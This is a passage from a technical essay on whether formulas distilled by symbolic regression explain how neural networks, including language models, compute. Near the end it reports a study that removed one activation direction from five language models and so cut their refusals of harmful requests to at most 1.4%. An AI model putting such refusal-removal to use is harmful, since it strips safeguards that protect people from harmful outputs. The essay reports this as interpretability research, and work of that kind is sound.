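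Desmond's test on one dataset is weak evidence for the conclusion that most programs fail even on very simple problems. The programs ran mostly on default settings, and PySR and DataModeler had neither an exponential nor a square among their operators, so they could express the normal curve only in an unusual form. PySR did much better in *Complex Equation Learner* (Garmaev, Gauché and Fink, 2026), which ran it five times on each of ten known formulas, including fractions, a logarithm and a square root. On nine of the ten, its mean squared error outside the range of the training data averaged less than 0.001.

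The same problem was milder on noisy data. On the 32 cosmic chronometers, PySR found the true front up to complexity 6, but from 7 to 10 it missed formulas that fitted up to 2 nats better. This would not have changed the choice by description length, because the selected formula, $\theta_0x^2$, has only five nodes.

PySR would still not have reported that winner. It keeps only the most accurate formula at each complexity, and $1414 \times 0.31^{-x}$ also has five nodes but fits slightly better (7.57 nats of error against 8.36). Its total description is longer, 20.08 nats against 16.39, because it has two constants to encode. Even a perfect search would therefore discard the formula with the shortest description if it ranked candidates by accuracy and node count. Selecting by description length requires applying it during the search or saving formulas that are not on the accuracy-complexity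 front.

### Arithmetic in a small language model

The effects of the search and the rule are hardest to separate when nobody knows the right formula, as in Tan and colleagues' study of arithmetic in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They asked the model to add or multiply three-digit numbers, convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and count the 1s in a string of six binary digits. The model always gave its most probable response, and a script extracted the final number. PySR then used SymTorch's default operators to search for a formula relating the inputs to these numbers.

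For addition, multiplication and temperature, the correct formula was on the front but PySR's selection passed over it. The published formula for addition seems to lack a plus sign, since as printed it multiplies the two numbers. With the sign restored, it is

$$x_0 + x_1\left(1.07 + \frac{1}{x_0 - 70.16} - \epsilon\left(x_1 + \frac{1}{\sin(x_1) + 0.80}\right)\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number.

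If the extra terms describe systematic errors by the model, as Tan and colleagues believe, they should predict its mistakes on sums that were not used in the search.

The other explanation is that the model's mistakes are irregular and the search used whatever operators it had to fit a few of them. Sines and reciprocals are well suited to this. A reciprocal can make a spike at a single input, like the fraction that led to the wrong choice under the BIC. At whole numbers, $\sin(x)$ varies almost like a random sequence, so a formula can use it to pick out a few numbers that have nothing else in common. If this explanation is right, the extra terms should be useless on new sums, and different runs should produce different terms.

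The sine is unlikely to describe systematic errors in any case. An error that depends on the last digit of a number repeats every 10, while $\sin(x)$ repeats about every 6.28. Tan and colleagues allowed only a single variable or constant inside a sine, so the search could not change the period to 10 by using $\sin(2\pi x/10)$. The formula therefore could not have shown the pattern even if the errors do follow the digits.

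#### How one bad answer can change the choice

A few wrong answers can be enough for PySR to pick a longer formula over plain addition. Suppose, for example, that the model answers 1,000 sums and gets 990 right. Nine of its answers are wrong by 100 and one is wrong by 500. The mean squared error of $x_0 + x_1$ is then 340. A longer formula with a spike that matches only the worst answer has an error of 90.

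Plain addition would win if PySR chose by score alone. The best constant has an error of about 135,000, so $x_0+x_1$ scores $\tfrac12\ln(135{,}000/340) = 2.99$. The longer formula can score at most $\ln(340/90) = 1.33$, even if it is only one unit more complex than its neighbour on the front. But by default PySR considers only formulas with a loss of at most 1.5 times the lowest. That limit is 135 or below here, so PySR excludes plain addition before comparing scores.

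It is unclear whether SymTorch used this threshold. If it did, a single bad answer could explain why the correct formula was not chosen. If it used the score alone, plain addition must have fitted the model's answers much worse than in this example, or a longer formula must have removed nearly all of the remaining error.

The script may have caused some of the wrong answers by extracting the wrong number from the model's responses, which often included explanations and intermediate steps. This is worth checking because the temperature formula, as printed, gives about 33 °F at 20 °C and 36 °F at 100 °C, where the correct values are 68 °F and 212 °F. The formula may be misprinted, or the script may sometimes have extracted the 32 from the conversion rule.

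#### Four numbers to check

The multiplication formula gives a prediction that is easy to test. Its extra fraction, $1/(1.66 - 31.3\sin(x_0))$, spikes at 132, 842 and 933 as well as at 223. All four numbers have nearly the same sine because 355 is extremely close to $113\pi$.

The published constants are rounded, but any values that round to them give the fraction an absolute value of at least about 90 at these four numbers. Its absolute value is below 4 at every other three-digit number. For $x_1 = 500$, the formula's error in the product is therefore at least about 45,000 when $x_0$ is one of the four numbers, and less than 2,000 otherwise.

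There is no obvious reason why a language model would do worse on exactly these numbers. If Llama multiplies by 132, 842 and 933 about as well as by their neighbours, the fraction does not describe a systematic error. If Llama is wrong only when multiplying by 223, or only for one product involving 223, the search probably used the fraction to fit that mistake. A few hundred prompts would be enough to check.

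#### Counting

Counting was the only task for which the correct formula was not on the front. Tan and colleagues suggest that this failure is linked to theoretical results showing that transformers of limited precision cannot count exactly in inputs of arbitrary length. But those results do not predict failure on six-digit strings.

The published formula ignores the last two digits and, as printed, gives about −4.8 for the string 000000. Tan and colleagues do not report its loss, so it is unclear how closely it matches the model's answers. A formula is hardly necessary here, because a table could list the model's answers to all 64 such strings.

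### Controls for search bias

Three controls would help separate what the model does from search bias, the tendency of a search to return some formulas for reasons unrelated to the network. Tan and colleagues report none of these controls for the arithmetic tasks, so it remains unclear whether the formulas found for those tasks reflect the model or search bias.

#### Other seeds and operator sets

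The simplest control is to repeat the search with different random seeds, and then with different operators. The resulting formulas may look different, since many formulas can express the same function, but they should make the same correction to plain addition on each input. If searches with and without sines produce corrections at the same inputs, the corrections come from the data.

Agreement between runs on the same queries is not enough, because one badly wrong answer will cause a spike in every run. The repeats therefore need fresh queries as well as new seeds, whereas Douven's 50 repeats changed only the seed.

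Repeating a search can also show how often it adds unnecessary parts. Garmaev and colleagues ran PySR five times on data from the straight line $1.87x_1 + 2.01$, which needs five nodes, and the formulas it returned had 6.8 nodes on average. The errors were negligible, so at least one run must have returned a formula that was longer than necessary.

#### A known function with matched errors

The second control runs the same search on a function known to have no systematic errors. For addition, a researcher could shuffle the model's mistakes across the inputs and add them to the correct sums, which keeps the sizes of the mistakes but removes any connection with the inputs. If the search still returns sines and reciprocals, and they lower the loss by about as much as before, their appearance in the original formula is not evidence of a systematic error.

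With 99 shuffled copies, this becomes a statistical test. By chance alone, the search would lower the loss more on the real answers than on any of the copies 1% of the time. Each search took Tan and colleagues between 5 and 15 minutes on a laptop chip, so 99 searches would take between 8 and 25 hours. For multiplication, shuffling percentage errors would make more sense, because mistakes tend to grow with the size of the answer.

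A positive result would show that the mistakes depend on the inputs, but not that a sine is the right way to describe those mistakes.

Vafa and colleagues ran a simpler version of this as a control for their planetary transformer. It showed only that the search could find Newton's law from predictions without errors like the transformer's. Matching the errors matters because a search may add extra terms to fit irregular mistakes.

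#### New inputs

The most direct control is to compare the formulas on new queries, which are easy to find because there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers. If the longer formula is closer than $x_0 + x_1$ to the model's answers on several thousand new pairs, it has captured something systematic; otherwise, its extra terms only fitted the original queries. The comparison should report how many of the model's answers each formula nearly matches as well as the average error, because a few large errors can dominate an average.

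Garmaev and colleagues tested all their formulas on new inputs inside and outside the range of the training data, and treated low error outside it as a practical sign that a method had found the true form. For one ratio of two quadratics, PySR's mean squared error over five runs averaged 0.00005 inside the range and 2.1 outside it. At least one run had therefore returned a formula that was nearly perfect inside the range but clearly wrong outside it.

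A formula's failure outside the range is harder to interpret for a language model than for the known functions that Garmaev and colleagues used. Llama may handle four-digit numbers differently, so a formula could describe its three-digit sums correctly and still fail on longer ones. The fair test of Tan and colleagues' conclusion is therefore to use new pairs of three-digit numbers.

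## Whether the formula describes how the network computes

People who distil a network often want to learn its mechanism, the internal steps that turn an input into an output. The usual argument from formula to mechanism runs as follows:

1. The formula matches the network's outputs.
2. It is the simplest formula that does.
3. Therefore the network computes its outputs in the way the formula describes.

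Physicists reason in much the same way when they accept a simple law because it fits their measurements. They can't inspect the mechanism behind a planet's orbit, but anyone who has a network's weights can record every value inside it and so test each step.

### Whether the formula matches the network

The Lorenz equations that Tan and colleagues distilled had about twice the network's mean squared error on the training trajectory (15.5 against 8.2). Both errors are far smaller than the variance of the rates of change, about 8,650. Even if the two sets of errors always pointed in opposite directions, the equations would still reproduce more than 99% of the variance in the network's outputs.

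On new trajectories, however, the equations predicted the Lorenz system better than the network did. A faithful description of the network would have repeated its mistakes, so the equations became more accurate by departing from the network. Tan and colleagues suggest that the network learned piecewise rules that fail on new trajectories. If so, the equations omit rules that any account of the network's mechanism would have to include.

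Tan and colleagues also held the equations fixed and retrained the linear encoder and decoder, which lowered the error on the training trajectory from 15.5 to 12.5. Retraining helps with prediction, but it produces a new model, whose lower error isn't evidence about the original model.

### Smoother teacher networks

In other cases, a short formula doesn't match the network even on ordinary data. In *Teaching the Teacher*, Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026) attribute this to the way the outputs of ordinary networks, though accurate, change sharply between nearby inputs. The simple formulas that symbolic regression favours cannot follow these changes.

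To remedy this, they train a smoother teacher network by adding a penalty equal to $\lambda$ times the average squared slope of the network's output with respect to its inputs. The table shows the effect on a dataset of Californian house prices.

| Model | Average slope | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 34.9 | 0.77 |
| Network with $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Network with $\lambda = 0.3$ | 0.39 | 0.56 |
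| Network with $\lambda = 1$ | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Formula fitted directly to the data | 0.63 | 0.43 |

With $\lambda = 0.3$, the network is smoother and more accurate than the formula fitted directly to the data. But compared with the ordinary network, its slopes are about 90 times smaller and it is much less accurate.

Dhar and colleagues then distilled formulas from ordinary and smoothed networks on 20 datasets, with 50 trials each. Smoothing raised the formulas' $R^2$ by 0.053 on average. The median gain was smaller, about 0.03, because three datasets accounted for more than half of the total gain. On one of the three, a dataset about football players, $R^2$ rose from 0.11 to 0.33.

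These scores measure how well the formulas predict the data, so they show that smoothing gives more useful formulas, but not that the formulas explain the original networks. On the house prices, given their accuracies, the predictions of the ordinary network and the one with $\lambda = 0.3$ must differ by at least 0.19 standard deviations (root mean square). If someone deploys the smoother network, a formula that matches it can describe the deployed model. The same formula doesn't explain the ordinary network, because the penalty removed the irregularities that made that network hard to describe.

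### Whether the simplest formula is the mechanism

If a formula does match the network, the argument relies on simplicity, but what is simple in algebra may not be simple for a network. A sine is short in algebra, but a ReLU network can only approximate it. A ReLU network can compute $\max(0, x)$ with a single unit, but SymTorch's default operator set has no maximum, so the search would have to approximate the function.

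Even among formulas that use the right kind of operation, there may be several short candidates. For example, XOR equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It can be written as "($A$ or $B$) and not ($A$ and $B$)", which has eight nodes, or as "($A$ and not $B$) or ($B$ and not $A$)", which has nine. If "and not" counts as a single operator, both have seven. A one-node difference that depends on the operator set is hardly a reason to think that a network computes XOR the first way.

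Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. They looked for explanations in two ways:

- They listed every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects inputs to the output, and ran each one with the rest of the network deleted. Of these circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", consistently with its activations. There were 536 such readings per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total.
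- They started from two different algorithms for XOR and searched for units that carried the algorithms' intermediate values. They tested each match by changing those values inside the network and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Each of the 85 circuits is sufficient on its own, but the intact network may use several at once, so they need not be rival explanations. Such redundancy cannot explain why a single circuit has hundreds of readings, because these assign different logic to the same units.

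The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. No network had only one circuit with only one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not list all of its circuits, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 that worked. Large language models could still be less ambiguous, but Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who believes this should show why the problem would disappear with size.

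In these experiments, simplicity was not enough to identify a single explanation, even though the researchers had access to every internal value. Someone who fits a formula only to inputs and outputs has much less evidence.

### Systems with identical behaviour

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two systems of four units, each of which is on or off. In the first, the units feed back into one another, and the input reaches the output through all the other units. In the second, the input passes along a single chain with no feedback. For every input, the two systems have exactly the same output probabilities after two time steps.

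We can't distinguish these systems by setting the input and reading the output at that moment, however many trials we run, but we can by recording one internal unit. If the system is the one with feedback, recording one unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in its favour after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four.

He and colleagues prove a general rule for the cost of such tests. Let $\alpha$ be the accepted probability of confirming a false claim, and let $D^*$ be the information per trial, in nats, that separates the true mechanism from the closest one for which the claim is false. A test that is sure to confirm a true claim needs at least

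$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials on average. With odds of 20 to 1, $\ln 20$ is about 3.0, so 17 trials correspond to about 0.18 nats each. For outputs alone $D^*$ is zero, and the claim cannot be established at any cost. The same limit applies to any formula fitted only to a network's outputs.

The 17 trials only distinguish between two systems that the researchers had fully specified in advance. Identifying an unknown mechanism is much harder. The two systems also match only at the chosen delay, and reading the output at another time might reveal a difference.

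Ordinary training also produces differences of this kind, though the networks then behave only similarly, not identically. He and colleagues examined ten training runs of the language model Pythia-160m that differed only in random seed. On one task, completing a sentence with the right one of two names, all ten versions got 91 to 99% right. In two of them, a single attention head (a component that moves information between words) carried the answer. Four versions needed exactly two heads, and three needed exactly three. In the last, no pair was enough, and the smallest sufficient set the researchers found had five heads. In the run they followed most closely, accuracy stayed above 94% for most of training, while the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from 93% to 29%.

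### Five force laws from one transformer

Vafa and colleagues ran PySR on their planetary transformer and got a different force law for each of five samples. They concluded that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a new law each time.

Their procedure supports a weaker conclusion. They trained the transformer once to predict force magnitudes, then drew five random samples of 1,000 predictions each from the same pool, so a single function produced all five samples. At most one of the five formulas can be that function, and the differences between them must come from the choice of points and the search.

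The formulas also look like failed fits. One makes the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19m_1))$. If $m_1$ is the planet's mass in solar masses, as the paper's notation suggests, it is at most 0.001, so the expression equals 0.5403 for every planet and the formula predicts the same force for all of them. Two others contain $1/m_1$ inside a sine. For such small masses, $1/m_1$ ranges from a thousand to ten million, so the sine varies almost randomly.

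A search is likely to return formulas like these when it finds no smooth pattern within its size limit, which was 20 here. The transformer's force predictions may be too irregular for a short formula. The wide range of the forces may also have contributed. The strongest force in these simulations is about two billion times the weakest, and both the training and the search measured absolute error, so the few strongest forces counted far more than the rest. A useful test would be to score each formula on the other four samples. If all five did about equally well on every sample, we could learn nothing about the transformer from the differences between them.

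A test that does not use PySR gives better evidence about the transformer. Vafa and colleagues trained copies of it on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the planets' true masses, positions and velocities. They then compared the copies' extrapolations with those of a model that was given these quantities. The extrapolations matched poorly, which suggests that the transformer does not readily use the quantities in Newton's laws.

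The control in this study shows that a formula can fit a model's outputs, be simple and even be the true law without describing how the model computes. PySR recovered Newton's law from the control model for all five samples. But that model only looks up the two stored examples with the most similar masses, positions and velocities, and averages their forces. It never multiplies two masses or divides by a squared distance.

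#### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the internal workings of the transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released. The transformer receives each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so at the start of training, its internal codes for neighbouring positions are no more alike than those for distant ones. Liu and colleagues fitted a linear formula, called a probe, to predict the true coordinate from the code for each symbol, and the probe's $R^2$ was only 0.86. Without accurate positions, the transformer could hardly calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

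They then trained transformers on a simplified version of the task, with ordinary numbers as inputs. When a transformer received the last 100 positions, probes recovered the shape of the orbit's ellipse with an $R^2$ of 0.998 and the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.9. When it received only two positions, the values were about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force. Liu and colleagues call the first kind of transformer Keplerian, because it seems to fit a curve and continue it, and the second Newtonian.

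The true law of motion is the same in both cases, so finding it in a transformer's predictions would not show which method the transformer used. Probes are not conclusive either, because they can show that a quantity is present in the network but not that later steps use it. Researchers also have to know in advance which quantity to look for.

### Formulas for separate components

To support a claim about mechanism, researchers need evidence from inside the network. They can, for example, distil each component into its own formula. If one component's outputs follow $g$ and the next component's follow $h$, the network computes $g(x)$ and then $h(g(x))$, at least approximately. A single formula for the whole network cannot show these steps, but distilling the components still doesn't show how each one computes its own part.

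Fitting a formula to each component helps only if the components do separate jobs. Tan and colleagues warn that a network may split one function across several components, so that no piece has a meaningful formula. Their graph networks avoid this because the architecture assigns pairs of particles to one component. Even then, that component may output either forces or accelerations.

#### Putting the formula into the network

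Researchers can also replace a component with its formula and see whether the rest of the network still works. Tan and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 28 layers. Each layer contains a block called an MLP, which takes in and returns 1,536 numbers. This is too many for symbolic regression, so they compressed the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to 8 using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. They then fitted one formula to each of the 8 outputs.

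To separate the effect of the formulas from that of the compression, they ran a control that compressed the inputs and outputs in the same way but kept the original MLP in between. Another control skipped the MLP. The table shows how much each change raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word or word fragment. The unmodified model's perplexity was 10.8.

| MLPs changed | Formulas | Compression only | Skipped |
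|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 |

When one MLP was replaced, the formulas raised the perplexity about as much as the compression alone. Tan and colleagues conclude that the compression causes most of the increase and the formulas add little. That is a fair reading for most layers, but in the model's second layer the compression raised the perplexity by 4.8 and the formulas raised it by 1,982.

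The formulas look weaker as explanations when compared with skipping the MLPs. Removing the least important MLP raises the perplexity by 0.57, and replacing it with formulas still raises it by 0.44, so the formulas recover only about a fifth of what that MLP contributes. With four MLPs replaced, they recover about a third. Some of this recovery may not come from the formulas, because PCA subtracts the average output before compressing and adds it back afterwards, and a constant alone might have part of the same effect. Tan and colleagues do not report a control that replaces the formulas with a constant.

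When four or more MLPs are replaced, the formulas damage the model less than the original MLPs do with the same compression applied. As with the Lorenz equations, the formulas perform better because they differ from the component they were fitted to. This is useful for speed, since replacing four MLPs made the model 9.8% faster, but it is a reason to be cautious about reading the formulas as descriptions of the MLPs.

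A successful substitution shows that a formula is accurate enough for the rest of the network on the inputs tested. But the test only checks the component's outputs, so any other function with nearly the same outputs would also pass.

### Swapping internal values

An interchange intervention tests whether a network computes the intermediate steps of a formula. Researchers run the network on one input, replace some of its internal activations with those from a different input, and check whether the output changes as the formula predicts.

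We could test whether the SymTorch demo's formula, $x_0\sin(x_0) + 2.636\sin(x_4) - 3.764$, describes how the network computes by starting with the hypothesis that a certain group of units carries the value of $2.636\sin(x_4)$.

1. Run the network on an input with $x_0 = 0.5$ and $x_4 = 0.2$. The formula gives −3.00.
2. Run it on a second input with $x_0 = 0.8$ and $x_4 = 0.9$, for which the formula gives −1.13, and record the activations of the suspected units.
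3. Run the first input again with the recorded activations in place of the units' own.

If the units carry only $2.636\sin(x_4)$, the output should be −1.46, the value for the old $x_0$ and the new $x_4$. If the output stays at −3.00, the units do not affect it in this case. If it moves to −1.13, the units also carry information about $x_0$. A convincing test would repeat this for many pairs of inputs.

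This test can count against a formula in a way that output data cannot. If no group of units behaves as though it carries $2.636\sin(x_4)$, the network probably does not compute that term as a separate step. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect matches for two different algorithms using the same kind of test. Replacing activations can also put a network into a state it never reaches by itself. Méloux and colleagues cite a debate over whether this sometimes activates dormant pathways and gives a false picture of how the network normally works.

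The number of interventions matters too. He and colleagues tested claims that a small set of attention heads carries an answer, meaning that swapping those heads' outputs changes the answer on more than, say, 90% of prompts. When they estimated this share from 100 prompts, they accepted 38% of claims that were false by half a percentage point. With 2,000 prompts, they still accepted 16%.

By their rule, confirming that the success rate is above a 90% threshold, with a 5% risk of error, takes at least about 1,260 interventions if the true rate is 92% and about 5,200 if it is 91%. Halving the gap between the true rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed.

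Such tests are still practical. On seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues confirmed 220 of 223 claims that a given number of heads is enough, using between 32 and 45,000 interventions each. Showing that no smaller set is enough is harder. Ruling out every pair of heads in a model took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions. This matters for arguments from simplicity, because calling a mechanism the simplest implies that every simpler one fails.

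### Exact formulas from the weights

For ReLU networks, there is a way to obtain a formula without a search. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, translate a network's weights into a logic whose truth values can be any number from 0 to 1. Its basic operations are

$$\neg x = 1 - x, \qquad x \oplus y = \min(1, x+y), \qquad x \odot y = \max(0, x+y-1).$$

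When the inputs are only 0 or 1, these operations are the ordinary "not", "or" and "and". A ReLU unit that adds two inputs and subtracts 1 computes $\max(0, x+y-1)$, which is exactly $x \odot y$. For example, inputs of 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.5.

The method gives each unit a formula in terms of the units that feed it, so the result keeps the network's layers. The basic version requires that the weights be whole numbers, that the inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1, and that the network meet a mild condition that excludes degenerate cases. Zhang and Bölcskei extend it to fractional and real weights by adding operations to the logic.

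The formulas describe every intermediate value exactly, and they don't depend on queries, a tolerance or a measure of complexity. A second procedure can rebuild the original network from them, so they contain as much information as the network. For a component as large as the one in Tan and colleagues' graph networks, an exact description would be no easier to read than the weights.

The obvious next step is to simplify the formulas, but this can discard the mechanism. Writing $\rho(x)$ for $\max(0,x)$, Zhang and Bölcskei compare two networks:

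$$\rho(1-\rho(1-x)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \rho(x)-\rho(x-1).$$

The first network has two hidden layers and the second has one, but their outputs are the same for every $x$. For inputs between 0 and 1, both return $x$. In the logic, the first network computes $\neg(\neg x)$, which the rule for double negation reduces to $x$. The shorter formula gives the exact output but omits the two steps that the network performs.

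Zhang and Bölcskei prove in general that two networks of the kind they study compute the same function if and only if the rules of the logic can turn one network's formulas into the other's. Simplifying a formula can therefore produce one that describes a different network with the same function. To say that a large network computes a force or a sine, one must still group its exact steps into larger ones, which can reintroduce the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found.

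### When prediction or control is enough

Many users do not need to know how the network computes. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view, on which an explanation only has to predict well or help people control a system. They compare rival explanations of a network to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics. The two versions describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, so physicists use whichever is more convenient.

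On this view, the Lorenz equations succeed because they predict new trajectories better than the network does. A formula for a magnet's motion also doesn't need to match a network's internal steps if researchers can use it to find the inputs that make the real machine fail.

Control sometimes involves changing the network itself, and a partial account may be enough for that too. A study by He and colleagues tested five language models that refused between 65% and 91% of a set of harmful requests. In each model, they looked for a single direction in the internal activations that the refusals depended on. After they removed it, the models refused at most 1.4% of the requests. Confirming that the removal worked took no more than 200 trials per model. This method controls refusals without a full account of how the models decide to refuse.

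The pragmatic reply justifies using a formula, but not concluding that the network computes in the way the formula describes. A formula that predicts outputs can show the effect of changing the inputs within the tested range, but not the effect of deleting a unit, editing a weight or retraining one layer, because two networks with the same formula can respond differently to those changes. An auditor looking for a hidden mechanism behind normal behaviour has the same problem, since networks with and without the mechanism could give identical answers to every query the auditor tries.
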